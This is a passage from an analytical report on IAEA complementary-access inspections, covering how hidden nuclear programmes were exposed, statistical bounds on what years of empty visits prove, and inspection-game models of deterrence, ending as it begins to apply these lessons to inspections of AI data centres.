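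Nobody outside the South Korean government can separate these motives, and the government benefits from saying it had not known. The problem with the innocent explanation is that the IAEA had been asking about this same laser centre since 2002. Officials had good reason to question the scientists then, and either did not ask or did not get a truthful answer. The situation changed in 2004, when the government had to make a formal declaration and inspectors gained the right to check it. The most reasonable conclusion is that the protocol prompted the confession and that the prospect of sampling was probably part of the reason. The evidence does not show that visits alone would have been enough.

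### Discovery, confirmation or confession

The table sorts the findings by the role complementary access played. For South Korea, it includes the missions of August to November 2004, because the IAEA did not separate them from complementary access visits.

| Finding | First sign of the work | Discovering a programme | Confirming a tip | Prompting a confession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad, 2019 | Israeli allegation | No, although the enriched particles raised a new question | Yes | No |
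| Varamin, 2020 | Information the IAEA already held | No | Yes | No |
| Marivan, 2020 | Information the IAEA already held | No | Weakly, since the uranium may have another source | No |
| Lavisan-Shian | Satellite images and later information about a uranium disc | No | No, because Iran had levelled the site | No |
| Iran's enrichment work, admitted in 2003 | Outside information, then ordinary and voluntary visits | No | No, because Iran was not yet applying the protocol | No |
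| South Korea's plutonium experiment | Samples from ordinary safeguards work | No | Only after the admission | Probably not |
| South Korea's laser enrichment | IAEA interest in the laser centre from 2002 | No | Only after the disclosure | Probably in part |
| South Korea's uranium metal | IAEA missions after the August disclosure | In part: further undeclared work in a case already open | No | Yes, during the missions |

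## How hidden nuclear programmes have come to light, and what the lack of a discovery shows

Inspectors have used complementary access since the late 1990s, but as far as anyone outside the IAEA can tell, no visit has discovered a hidden nuclear programme that nobody had already pointed out. The visits have had few known opportunities to do so, because nearly all the hidden nuclear work that has come to light since 1991 was in countries without a working Additional Protocol, where inspectors had no right to make them.

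### What exposed each programme

The table lists the main cases. It leaves out South Korea, which had a protocol in force when it disclosed its experiments in 2004, and South Africa, which announced in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear bombs before it joined the NPT.

| Hidden work | Year of exposure | What first exposed it | Protocol in force at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq: weapons programme | 1991 | Defeat in war, then inspections on United Nations orders, with help from defectors | No (the model text dates from 1997) |
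| Romania: plutonium separation | 1992 | A new government's own report | No (as above) |
| North Korea: plutonium separation | 1992 | IAEA samples that contradicted the country's declaration | No (as above) |
| Iran: plants at Natanz and Arak | 2002 | An Iranian opposition group | No |
| North Korea: uranium enrichment | 2002 | The United States government | No |
| Libya: weapons programme | 2003 | American and British intelligence, and Libya's decision to give the programme up | No |
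| Egypt: unreported experiments | 2004–2005 | IAEA analysts, who read about them in published research | No |
| Syria: reactor at Dair Alzour | 2007 | An Israeli air strike | No |
| Iran: enrichment plant at Fordow | 2009 | Western intelligence services | No (Iran had stopped applying its protocol in 2006) |
| Syria: fuel plant and uranium store | 2025–2026 | IAEA samples, then a new government's declaration | No |

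#### Iraq

Before the 1991 war, inspectors had visited three or four buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear centre. Dimitri Perricos, whom the Washington Institute quotes, led an IAEA team there after the war and found a whole area that safeguards inspectors had never entered, where Iraq had done most of its secret development work.

The United Nations Security Council ordered new inspections in Iraq in April 1991, with far wider powers. Even then, the first team almost missed the programme. *Proliferation Alert!*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center of how the IAEA reports violations, quotes David Kay, one of the inspectors, as recalling that the team's report would have said it had seen "everything, and they, the Iraqis, have nothing". The IAEA never issued that report, because the second inspection found extensive undeclared weapons work.

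Defectors also helped expose hidden programmes. The US National Academies mention high-level defectors from Iraq and North Korea, and judge that human sources are the surest way to find a secret store of nuclear material. Such a store needs few people and little activity, so it produces few communications for an intelligence service to intercept.

#### Romania and North Korea

In 1992 Romania's new government discovered that scientists under the former dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. It asked the IAEA for a special inspection, which confirmed its account. The amount was trivial, but inspectors would probably not have learned of it without the change of government. The IAEA now takes swipe samples in the shielded rooms where scientists can separate plutonium.

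North Korea is the only large case in which the inspectors' own measurements came first. It declared its nuclear material on 4 May 1992, and inspectors began work three weeks later. When the IAEA analysed the declared plutonium, the results did not fit the dates in the declaration. North Korea had separated plutonium at least once before without reporting it. In February 1993 the United States supported the IAEA's case with satellite images of a trench running from the plutonium laboratory to an underground waste tank.

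In North Korea, the inspectors were already on the right site, and governments had suspected the country for years because it had delayed its safeguards agreement. The inspectors had no comparable advantages with North Korea's enrichment work. The United States announced in October 2002 that North Korea had admitted to an enrichment programme, and the IAEA had no part in exposing it.

Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, writes that the IAEA detected the violation in only one of the four most prominent recent cases, North Korea. He adds that in all four, the agency seemed to be meeting its formal targets for detecting missing material in time. Those targets apply to declared material, so inspectors could meet them while a government carried out undeclared nuclear work elsewhere.

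#### Iran, Libya and Egypt

An Iranian opposition group revealed the plants at Natanz and Arak in August 2002, as recounted in *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019) by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that campaigned against the 2015 nuclear deal. The group was the first public source on Natanz, but intelligence services may well have known about the plant earlier.

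US, French and British intelligence services discovered Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain near the Iranian city of Qom, and the three countries' leaders announced the discovery in September 2009. Shortly before the announcement, Iran had sent the IAEA a vague letter about a second enrichment plant, apparently because it had realised that foreign intelligence services knew.

Libya had bought centrifuge technology on the black market. It began secret talks with Britain and the United States in 2003, and that October the two countries arranged the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. In December Libya announced that it would give up its weapons programmes, and inspectors then went in to verify what it had disclosed.

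Egypt's case was much smaller. IAEA analysts in Vienna found the evidence themselves by reading Egyptian scientists' published papers on uranium experiments that the government had never reported. The IAEA told its Board about the reporting failures in February 2005 and did not conclude that Egypt had a weapons programme.

#### Syria

Israel bombed an unfinished building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, in September 2007. According to La Nación's *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria’s past secret nuclear*, the site became public knowledge only because of the attack. Syria levelled the ground and did not fully answer the IAEA's questions, and the agency could only judge that the building had very likely been a reactor.

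In 2024 inspectors took samples at three other places with apparent links to the reactor. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025), the IAEA reported in September 2025 that the samples contained processed uranium. By then Syria's ruler, Bashar al-Assad, had fallen, and the new government had promised inspectors unrestricted access.

The largest find followed in 2026. On 17 July, Syria's new government told the agency in a letter that it had discovered a store of nuclear material (Davenport (2026), *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). Inspectors confirmed about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it already in fuel rods (Murphy (2026), *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). They also confirmed that Dair Alzour had been a reactor under construction, and that Syria had made the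 reactor's fuel inside the country. The reactor resembled the one at Yongbyon that made North Korea's plutonium, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026). Grossi said the Syrian reactor's design was very efficient at producing material for weapons (quoted in Liechtenstein (2026), *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*).

The Board closed the Syrian case by consensus on 9 September 2026 and declared that Syria was no longer in non-compliance (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*). Syria still had no additional protocol, and the European Union urged it to conclude one.

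The uranium had stayed outside safeguards for almost nineteen years after the air strike. During that time the IAEA's yearly findings about Syria were accurate but of little use, because they covered only declared material.

### What the cases say about complementary access

Complementary access was not available in any of the ten cases in the table, so none of them can count as a failure of it. Most of the evidence came from intelligence services, an opposition group, or governments that decided to disclose what they or their predecessors had done. The IAEA found the first evidence itself only for Egypt and for North Korea's plutonium, though it also found an early sign of the uranium in Syria.

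Intelligence services also make serious errors, so the IAEA should not leave the search for hidden programmes to them. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence misjudged the state of the country's weapons programmes. A study of nuclear intelligence by Ifri, a French research institute, starts from this failure. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq from November 2002 to March 2003 and correctly found no revived nuclear programme. The American-led Iraq Survey Group later searched the occupied country for Iraq's supposed weapons and did not find them.

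Hidden material is known to have escaped notice in one case where complementary access was available. Iran had been applying its protocol for about two years when it cleared Turquzabad in 2018, so inspectors could have asked to go there earlier, but it seems they had no reason to choose that site until Israel gave them one.

### How much a run of empty visits can prove

There is a simple formula for interpreting a long run of attempts with no success. Suppose that every visit has the same chance, *p*, of discovering a hidden programme, and that the result of one visit does not affect another. The chance that *n* visits all discover nothing is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set that chance at 5%:

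(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

3/*n* is called a 95% upper bound because, if the true chance of a discovery on each visit were any higher, there would be less than a one-in-twenty chance that all *n* visits would find nothing. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

The IAEA has not published a total for the visits made since the 1990s. Counts are available for eight separate twelve-month periods from 2003 to 2019, including 2010, for which Roberts gives 142. They add up to 962 visits, so 1,500 is a cautious estimate of the total. With 1,500 visits and no discovery, the upper bound on the discovery rate is 3/1,500, or 0.2% per visit, which is one discovery in every 500 visits. At the 2019 pace of 149 visits a year, 500 visits would take more than three years, so the record is compatible with anything from no discoveries to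 about one every three years.

The count of zero also depends on what counts as a discovery. Inspectors confirmed tips at three undeclared places in Iran in 2019 and 2020. If those finds count, there were three successes in 1,500 visits, and 0.2% is the best estimate of the success rate instead of its upper limit.

The formula assumes that visits are independent, which is doubtful. Japan received 24 visits in 2018 and 24 in 2019. If Japan had a secret plant and had kept it off the inspectors' list of places to visit, the plant would probably have stayed off the list for all 48 visits. Repeat visits to one country therefore add less information than the formula assumes.

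A more conservative calculation counts countries instead of visits. Of the 131 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol at the end of 2019, 55 received at least one visit in 2015, 2018 or 2019. If none of the 55 yielded a discovery, the upper bound is about 5% per country, compared with 0.2% per visit. The 5% figure is too pessimistic, since several visits to a country surely provide more evidence than one, but the bound depends heavily on whether each visit is treated as an independent test.

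### Why the bound does not limit the number of hidden programmes

A visit has at most a 0.2% chance of a discovery, but there could still be many hidden programmes. To discover one, inspectors have to go to the right place and then recognise what they find there, and the 0.2% bound applies to the two chances multiplied together. Inspectors who never go to the right place will discover nothing, however good they are at taking samples and however many programmes there are.

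#### The choice of places

Rockwood's survey found that most visits are to places that the government has declared. Complementary access to the rest of a known nuclear site could catch secret work there. Iraq hid much of its work in unvisited buildings at Tuwaitha, and Romania's scientists separated plutonium at a known research institute. But such visits could not catch a plant like Natanz, Fordow or Dair Alzour, which were all built elsewhere.

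Random visits would achieve little against a plant of that second type. Suppose that a government hides an enrichment plant in one of 10,000 industrial buildings. Inspectors visit five of these buildings a year at random, which is roughly the number of visits of all kinds that Germany received in 2019. They would always recognise the plant if they saw it. After 20 years and 100 visits, they would have had about a 1% chance of finding it. If they found nothing, someone who initially thought there was a 5% chance that the plant existed should lower that estimate only to about 4.95%.

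A clean result is much stronger evidence when the visit follows a good tip. Suppose that, based on intelligence, there is a 50% chance that a particular workshop has handled enriched uranium, and that swipe samples would reveal the uranium four times out of five. If the samples are clean, the probability falls to about 17%. With these numbers, one such visit is stronger evidence than 1,000 visits to buildings chosen at random. The yearly totals combine both types of visit, so they are a poor guide to how much the IAEA has ruled out.

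#### The choice of states

Governments can choose whether to accept a protocol, and a government planning secret nuclear work has a reason to refuse. The histories in the table fit this. Romania, Iraq and Libya have protocols in force, but each accepted one only after its hidden work had become known. North Korea, Iran, Egypt and Syria have none in force.

The lack of discoveries therefore comes mainly from countries that were willing to be inspected. It shows something about those countries but very little about countries that were unwilling.

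This argument has limits. Governments also refuse protocols for reasons of sovereignty, cost or bargaining, so a refusal is not evidence of a secret programme. Accepting a protocol does not prove that a government has nothing to hide, either. South Korea accepted one although its scientists had carried out secret experiments, perhaps because the officials who made the decision did not know about them. A government could also accept a protocol honestly and start a secret programme twenty years later.

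#### The choice of cases

The table includes only programmes that somebody exposed, so any that a country has hidden successfully are missing. It shows which sources led to the known discoveries, but not what share of hidden programmes intelligence services find or whether they do better than inspectors.

### Three ways to explain the record

#### There was nothing to find

Inspectors may have found no hidden programme in states with protocols because none existed. The best support for this comes from outside the IAEA. Intelligence services, defectors, opposition groups and new governments have exposed hidden work in several countries without protocols, but none of them has publicly exposed a current weapons programme in a state with a protocol fully in force. If inspectors were regularly missing programmes in those states, someone else would probably have revealed one by now.

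As a rough calculation, if outside sources eventually expose half of all hidden programmes, the chance that five programmes in states with protocols would all still be secret is about 3% (0.5⁵). For a single programme, the chance is 50%. The lack of a discovery by outside sources is therefore fairly good evidence against many hidden programmes but poor evidence against one. If outside sources expose only a fifth of programmes, the chance that all five would still be secret rises to about a third.

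Nobody knows what share of hidden nuclear programmes has come to light. Intelligence services presumably watch Iran and North Korea more closely than countries with good reputations, so a lack of reports about the second group is weaker evidence that those countries are hiding nothing. Even in Syria, which the IAEA and several governments had good reason to study, uranium stayed outside safeguards for almost two decades.

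#### Inspectors cannot find it this way

A more pessimistic explanation is that the visits are too few, too short and too dependent on outside information to discover a well-hidden plant. Iraq gives some idea of how much work it takes to rule out a secret programme with confidence. The IAEA began its post-war inspections there in May 1991, with powers far beyond those of any protocol. It took until October 1997 to explain in a full report why it no longer believed that Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons programme. Even then it had questions, according to Jacques Baute, a later head of the Iraq team. By comparison, most of the countries where inspectors used complementary access in 2018 received only one or two short visits.

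Better centrifuges could make hidden enrichment plants harder to find. The National Interest's *How to Find a Hidden Nuclear Facility* points out that Iran's IR-2m centrifuge separates uranium about three to five times as effectively as its older IR-1. A government with better centrifuges needs fewer of them and can hide them in a smaller building.

Governments also prepare for inspectors. FDD describes "deception folders" in Iran's nuclear archive, in which officials recorded the false information they had given the IAEA so that they could repeat it consistently. A short visit to an office or laboratory might not expose such a well-prepared false account, but physical samples could.

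Inspectors have trouble finding hidden nuclear sites, but they can find evidence of the work once they reach the right place, provided the government has not removed most of the ground. They discovered that North Korea's plutonium declaration was false even though they had weaker legal rights than an additional protocol gives. At Varamin, they found traces of work that had ended sixteen years earlier.

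#### The threat of a visit changed what governments did

Governments might have cancelled secret work, or moved it to a better hiding place, because inspectors could ask to see it. In either case, inspectors would find nothing. The visits would have succeeded if a government stopped the work, but if it moved the work, they would have made the programme harder to find and the clean results more misleading.

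Iran's archive shows how one government rearranged its work to avoid detection. In 2003, according to FDD, Iran split its weapons project into an overt part, which it placed in universities and research institutes and could describe as civilian, and a covert part for work it could not describe that way. FDD thinks Iran did this mainly because it feared an American attack after the invasion of Iraq. Inspectors were also asking difficult questions that year, and the documents do not show how much each pressure contributed.

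### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Under all three explanations, the public record would show a growing total of visits and no discovery. More years of the same totals therefore cannot show which explanation is right, though other kinds of evidence could.

Government archives would be the most informative source, especially after a change of regime. If a state with a protocol had hidden a programme, its papers might show that inspectors walked past the building or never came near it. If the state had abandoned a programme, minutes of the decision might mention the risk of inspection. If investigators searched thoroughly and found neither kind of record, they would have good reason to think that the state had no secret programme. So far, the countries that have opened up most fully, such as Iraq, Libya and Syria, had no protocol when they were hiding their programmes. Their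 papers can therefore show how governments deceived ordinary inspectors, but not how well complementary access worked.

Blind tests could measure whether complementary access works without waiting for a government's fall to expose a real programme. A cooperative state could set up a mock enrichment workshop, order some of the equipment, leave harmless traces of declared uranium inside, and tell only one or two senior IAEA officials. The test would show whether analysts noticed the purchases, whether they asked for a visit, and whether inspectors recognised the workshop. Even a dozen tests in different countries would provide better evidence about the chance of detection than another thousand visits with no known target. However, they would be expensive, and a friendly government might hide the workshop much less thoroughly than a hostile one would.

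Hidden nuclear work is so rare that inspectors need leads to find it, and truly random visits would be of limited use. If inspectors visited 300 randomly chosen buildings and found nothing, the same 3/*n* formula would put the upper limit on the share of such buildings with hidden nuclear work at 1%. In a country with 10,000 of them, that still allows for 100 secret plants, far more than anyone suspects.

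The most accessible evidence is already in the IAEA's files, in its notices to governments. The agency could use them to count how many visits followed a tip or an unexplained inconsistency, how many went to undeclared places, and how many of those produced physical evidence. It could publish worldwide totals without naming a country. If hundreds of visits to suspicious places had all found nothing, the case that there was nothing to find would be much stronger, but if there had been only ten such visits outside Iran, their finding nothing would be very little evidence about hidden programmes.

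## Whether the chance of a visit deters

Complementary access could prevent secret nuclear work even without a visit. A government might abandon a plan because inspectors could ask to see the building it meant to use. That would leave no samples and no dispute at the Board, so outsiders could not distinguish a government that gave up its plans from one that never had any.

The idea that the risk of detection deters states is as old as the modern safeguards system. The standard safeguards agreement, as quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, lists among its aims "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection", where diversion means taking material from peaceful uses for weapons. Complementary access extends the same reasoning to places the state has not declared. A paper from the Belfer Center adds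 that deterrence also depends on enforcement after discovery. Without the prospect of punishment, a government has little reason to hold back even if it expects to be caught.

### The inspection game

The US arms control agency commissioned the first serious mathematical studies of this problem in the early 1960s. These studies led to models called inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces a party that may gain from breaking a rule. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that leads the inspected party to act legally. Krieger et al. apply the same standard to the IAEA, counting safeguards as effective if obeying the rules is the state's best strategy, so a scheme can work perfectly without ever catching a violator.

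Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a version simple enough to work out by hand. A state that complies gains and loses nothing. A state that cheats gains *b* if nobody detects it and loses *c* if somebody does. If the chance of detection is *p*, the state can expect cheating to bring it

(1 − *p*)*b* − *pc*.

This is positive, so that cheating pays, only when

*p* < *b*/(*b* + *c*).

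Suppose a government values a secret weapons programme at 100 units and thinks that detection would cost it 300. The threshold is 100/400, or 25%. If the chance of detection is 10%, cheating is worth 90 − 30 = 60 units and the government goes ahead. At 40%, cheating is worth 60 − 120 = −60, and it complies. The threshold depends only on how the cost compares with the gain:

| Cost of detection compared with the gain | Chance of detection needed to deter |
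|---|---|
| A quarter as large | 80% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Three times as large | 25% |
| Nine times as large | 10% |

So inspectors can deter a government even if they would probably miss its programme, provided the penalty is heavy enough. But a government that miscalculates, or cheats for reasons outside the model, will usually succeed. In the example, three out of four such governments would succeed at the threshold. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI development, has a similar result. In its baseline case, a detection chance of about 32% removes the incentive to cheat, but a secret breakout would succeed about 68% of the time.

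False alarms make deterrence harder because an honest state also risks an accusation. If complying carries a 10% risk of a false alarm that loses the state 100 units, then complying is worth −10 instead of zero, and the threshold in the example rises from 25% to 27.5%. It would rise much more if inspectors often accused innocent states.

Officials have long complained that these models treat every government as a potential cheat. Avenhaus answers that to show that a state does best by obeying the rules, an analyst has to work out what it would get by breaking them.

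### What determines the chance of detection

In the formula, *p* is the government's own estimate of the chance that anyone exposes the programme in time to matter. The number of visits is only one influence on that estimate, and probably a fairly weak one.

To expose a hidden workshop, the IAEA must pick the right place, arrive while evidence remains, and recognise it. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a tip or an odd purchase leads inspectors to the workshop, a 90% chance that traces survive until they arrive, and an 80% chance that samples reveal them. The chance of all three is about 29%, which is just enough to deter the government in the example. If better intelligence raised the first chance to 50%, the overall chance would rise to 36%. By comparison, if a plant were hidden among 10,000 buildings, doubling random visits from 100 to 200 would raise the chance of finding it only from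 about 1% to 2%.

Notice time affects the second figure. In 24 hours, a government can remove documents and portable equipment, but it would struggle to clean uranium dust out of a ventilation system. Cleaning is more feasible over several months. If a long refusal cut the chance that traces survive from 90% to 30%, the total would fall from 29% to about 10%, well below the threshold. The right to a visit on a day's notice therefore deters much less if governments think they can stall, as Iran did for months in 2020.

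Visits can also help deter a government when they would not be enough on their own. Suppose intelligence services have a 15% chance of exposing a programme, and inspectors have an independent 12% chance. Neither would deter the government in the example, but the combined chance of about 25% would. In practice the two chances are not independent, because inspectors often act on intelligence.

#### Timing and surprise

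Detection has to come early enough. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001) adds a "critical time" to the inspection game, the longest that illegal activity can go undetected before the agreement fails in its purpose. If a government could build a bomb in a year, a visit that exposed the work after two years would help establish what had happened, as the samples from Varamin did, but would not count towards *p*.

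A state can also learn from past visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) builds on an older game in which an inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods while the inspected side keeps count. If the inspector has one inspection for twelve months and uses it in March, the state knows it won't be inspected again until the following year. The inspector does better by publicly committing to a random plan, revealing the odds but not the dates. The inspected side then complies for as long as any inspections remain.

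Complementary access fits this advice fairly well. The IAEA does not have a fixed number of visits for each country, so a government cannot assume after one visit that there will be no more that year. But the dozens of states that went without a visit in 2015, 2018 and 2019 may have concluded that their odds of getting one were very low.

#### Why nobody can put a number on it

At declared facilities, the IAEA aims for a 90% chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive material, as Baker notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Inspectors there have a list of items and can calculate how many to measure. They have no similar basis for calculating the chance of detecting a hidden plant, which could be anywhere in the country. *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, by Listner, Canty and colleagues,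 calls this calculation "an unsolved task" and suggests four ways to attempt it.

Listner and colleagues' simplest method assumes that the 90% figure for declared facilities also holds for hidden ones if the IAEA uses every available measure, and cuts it to 45% if the agency uses half of them. They admit that these numbers are almost impossible to validate. Another method divides the violations that the IAEA missed by all known violations, but there are few cases to count, and the best-hidden ones are missing. The other two methods break information analysis into smaller parts, but analysts would still have to estimate the chance of error in each.

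The gain and the loss are just as uncertain, because they depend on what a government wants and fears. The formula can show what would strengthen deterrence, but not whether a particular country is above or below the threshold.

### Making secret work slower and more expensive

To keep its work secret, even a government that expects to go undetected may have to avoid its best-equipped laboratories, buy parts through middlemen, or build a second plant when it already has a declared one. These measures reduce *b*, the gain from cheating.

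Listner and colleagues build this into their version of the inspection game. Experts score each step of a state's possible routes to weapons material on technical difficulty, time and cost. A route with twice the total score of the easiest one is worth half as much to the state. In the earlier example, pushing the government onto such a route would cut its gain from 100 to 50, and the chance of detection needed to deter it would fall from 25% to about 14%.

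A route with more steps also gives inspectors more chances to detect it. If a state must secretly import equipment, convert uranium and enrich it, and each step carries a separate 10% chance of detection, the chance that at least one step is detected is about 27%. Delay also gives inspectors more time. To have a 25% chance of detecting a five-year programme, inspectors and intelligence services need about a 5.6% chance each year. If secrecy stretches the programme to ten years, they need only about 2.8% a year.

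The government might not give up its ambitions, though. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that strong detection makes hiding less attractive and encourages "hedging", in which a state openly develops enrichment or reprocessing under safeguards and puts off any decision about weapons. Complementary access would then have deterred the secret plant, but the state would still be closer to a bomb than before. Other governments would at least know about the declared plant and could respond to it.

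### Letting honest states prove themselves

An Additional Protocol can also change what other governments believe. A country with a large nuclear industry and no interest in weapons has trouble showing that its intentions are peaceful, because a country with a secret programme would make the same promises. Accepting visits helps if a country with a secret programme has more to lose from them than an honest one.

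Suppose that by signing the protocol, any state loses 5 units to paperwork and disruption and gains 20 in trust. An honest state would have a net gain of 15. If the government in the earlier example were running a secret programme, a protocol that raised the chance of detection by ten percentage points would add an expected loss of 40 units, so it would not sign. If the visits had no chance of exposing the programme, that government would sign too, so signing is evidence of honesty only when there is some real chance of detection.

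Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, treat the choice to accept or refuse a protocol as a form of screening. Accepting one shows greater commitment, and refusing may raise suspicion, particularly if the state has the technology to build a weapon. They cite Libya, which accepted intrusive verification in 2003 to show that it had changed course. Giving up enrichment and reprocessing altogether, as the United Arab Emirates did in its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, may be a stronger signal, although some scholars call the protocol the strongest one available to a state that supports the nonproliferation regime and has benign intentions.

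#### What a refusal reveals

NTI's *Is the Additional Protocol 'Optional'?* (2011) counted 62 NPT members without nuclear weapons that had significant nuclear activities, of which 55 had signed a protocol. The other seven were Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela. North Korea was included because the validity of its withdrawal from the treaty was in dispute. The article warned that other countries would conclude that states which kept refusing a protocol were "worried about what the IAEA will find".

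That conclusion would have been right about North Korea, Syria and, on a much smaller scale, Egypt. No hidden weapons programme has come to light in the other four since. Refusal was a useful warning sign, but it would also have cast suspicion on several countries that refused for other reasons.

Some of those reasons are political. Brazil has objected to taking on new obligations while the nuclear-armed states keep their weapons, and Egypt points to Israel, which remains outside the NPT. Hibbs (2012), in *The Unspectacular Future of the IAEA Additional Protocol*, counted about half a dozen opponents with nuclear assets and thought they might not sign without a change of leadership. NTI also blamed the countries that sell nuclear technology. Several were considering contracts with states that refused the protocol, which would give those states less reason to accept it.

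NTI attributed some refusals to accept an additional protocol to misunderstanding. For example, Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, said in January 2011 that a protocol would let inspectors "check anything". NTI took this as a sign that he had been badly briefed, but Syria was hiding uranium at the time, so Assad may have understood the risk of letting inspectors in quite well.

### What studies have measured

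No published study seems to isolate the protocol's effect on whether governments start or continue secret nuclear work, though the available research covers related questions.

Respondents to Rockwood's survey reported better oversight of nuclear material, tighter export and import controls, and more international confidence in their programmes, and said that the benefits outweighed the work. All 20 states had a protocol, so there was no comparison group, and the evidence of greater confidence came from the inspected states, not from other governments. Better controls might make it harder for a company or a group of scientists to hide a nuclear programme from the government, but the survey did not measure this effect on behaviour.

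Kaplow (2014) tested statistically whether an institution's track record affects how well its members comply. States that give something up under a treaty expect others to do the same, and they judge from the institution's past performance whether this is likely. If so, each unpunished violation could weaken deterrence elsewhere. But Kaplow studied the nonproliferation regime as a whole, so the results cannot show what the protocol added. Peh and Park studied only North Korea, in a period when it had no protocol.

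In *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, Roberts found "scant evidence" that the IAEA had prevented diversion in time. This counts against confident claims of success, but such evidence would be scarce even if the IAEA had often succeeded.

A statistical study would face two large problems. Governments with nothing to hide are more willing to accept a protocol, and hidden programmes are rare. Suppose 2% of states would start one in a given decade without a protocol. Then 130 states with protocols would start 2.6 programmes on average if the protocol had no effect, and 1.3 if it halved the risk. Even if outsiders eventually found every programme, the chance of seeing none would be about 7% in the first case and 27% in the second, so a decade with no discoveries would be only modest evidence of deterrence.

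The European Union's experience may help researchers avoid the problem of self-selection. Sweden ratified its protocol in 2000 but could not apply it until April 2004, when all the other EU members had ratified theirs. Its starting date therefore depended partly on when other members ratified and had little to do with its own nuclear intentions. Researchers could compare the accuracy of Sweden's reports and the amount of forgotten material found there before and after that date with records from countries that started at other times. They could not learn much about weapons programmes this way, since nobody suspected Sweden of having one by then.

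### The case against deterrence

Sceptics can accept the inspection game and still doubt that complementary access deters the countries that might seek nuclear weapons. Most countries that accept visits don't want these weapons. For them, *b* is zero or negative, and they would comply even if no inspector ever came. Japan and Canada receive many visits, but their compliance is weak evidence that the visits deter.

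A government that wants a secret nuclear programme can avoid the visits by not bringing an additional protocol into force. At the end of 2024, 51 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had no protocol in force, according to figures in the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. A government can also stop applying its protocol, as Iran did in 2006 and again in 2021, both times during disputes with other governments over its nuclear programme. The visits ended when suspicion was high and they would have been most useful.

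North Korea went further and left the NPT. As Ford recounts, it announced its withdrawal in March 1993, after it was caught violating the treaty, but then suspended that decision. It left in January 2003, after American officials confronted it over secret enrichment, and has since tested nuclear weapons several times.

North Korea's case also shows how uncertain punishment is. Inspectors' samples pointed to 7–14 kg of separated plutonium, while the country had declared roughly 90 grams, according to Peh and Park. In April 1993 the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred it to the UN Security Council. The Council called on it to comply, but members could not agree on sanctions because China might veto them. The United States opened talks instead, and a 1994 deal froze North Korea's plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

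A government is harder to deter if it doubts that it will be punished. If the government in the earlier example thinks that, once detected, it would have only a one-in-three chance of suffering the 300-unit penalty, its expected penalty falls to 100 units, and the chance of detection needed to deter it doubles from 25% to 50%. Deterrence is weaker still if detection does not stop the programme. In the simple game, a state loses the gain from cheating when it is detected, but North Korea kept its nuclear programme and eventually built weapons. Such a state gains *b* whether or not it is detected, and detection only exposes it to the possible penalty. If the expected penalty is smaller than *b*, the state gains by cheating even when detection is certain, and no number of visits can deter it.

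### How far the objections reach

A state that willingly accepts a protocol may still need deterring later, because its intentions can change. A protocol can remain in force for decades, through changes of government and new security threats. A leader who becomes interested in nuclear weapons in 2040 may inherit a protocol that a predecessor signed willingly. Visits today matter partly because they maintain the expectation of visits in the future.

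A government without a protocol can start secret nuclear work without changing anything outsiders can see. A government that has one must either risk a visit or withdraw, which would attract attention. Iran publicly announced in 2021 that it would stop applying its protocol, so other governments could plan accordingly. But withdrawal is of limited value as a warning, because a state may withdraw for other reasons. Iran's parliament had required the step by law to press for relief from sanctions.

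Peh and Park respond to the problem of weak penalties by arguing that the IAEA can only detect violations, and that enforcement depends on governments. They accept that enforcement is "selective, political, and context-dependent", but argue that governments cannot act against a violation until somebody has detected it. In 1993 the Security Council based its demand on the Board's finding. Their argument answers the charge that the IAEA failed at its own job. It is much weaker as a defense of deterrence, because a government deciding whether to cheat cares about what will happen to it, not which institution is responsible.

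Uncertainty about what follows a Board finding can also either strengthen or weaken deterrence. North Korea got negotiations, while Israel attacked Iran the day after the Board's finding of June 2025. Israel had broader reasons than that finding, and the attack was not a penalty under the safeguards system. Even so, a cautious government might focus on the worst possible outcome, while a determined one might build its weapons before anyone could stop it.

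Complementary access is most likely to deter smaller violations in states that have accepted a protocol and want to keep their good reputation. South Korea's laser experiments were of this type. They brought modest scientific benefit and considerable embarrassment, so *c* was probably large compared with *b*. The work took place at a nuclear research institute, where a director considering a similar experiment today would have to assume that inspectors might take swipe samples from the laboratory on two hours' notice.

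## What the record suggests for short-notice inspections of AI developers and data centres

Companies train the most capable AI models by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months in large buildings called data centres. Several writers want international inspectors to check this work, and many of them take the IAEA as a model. No such inspectorate existed in late 2026, so this section compares more than twenty years of IAEA visits with what are mostly plans for AI inspections.

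### Inspection powers in late 2026

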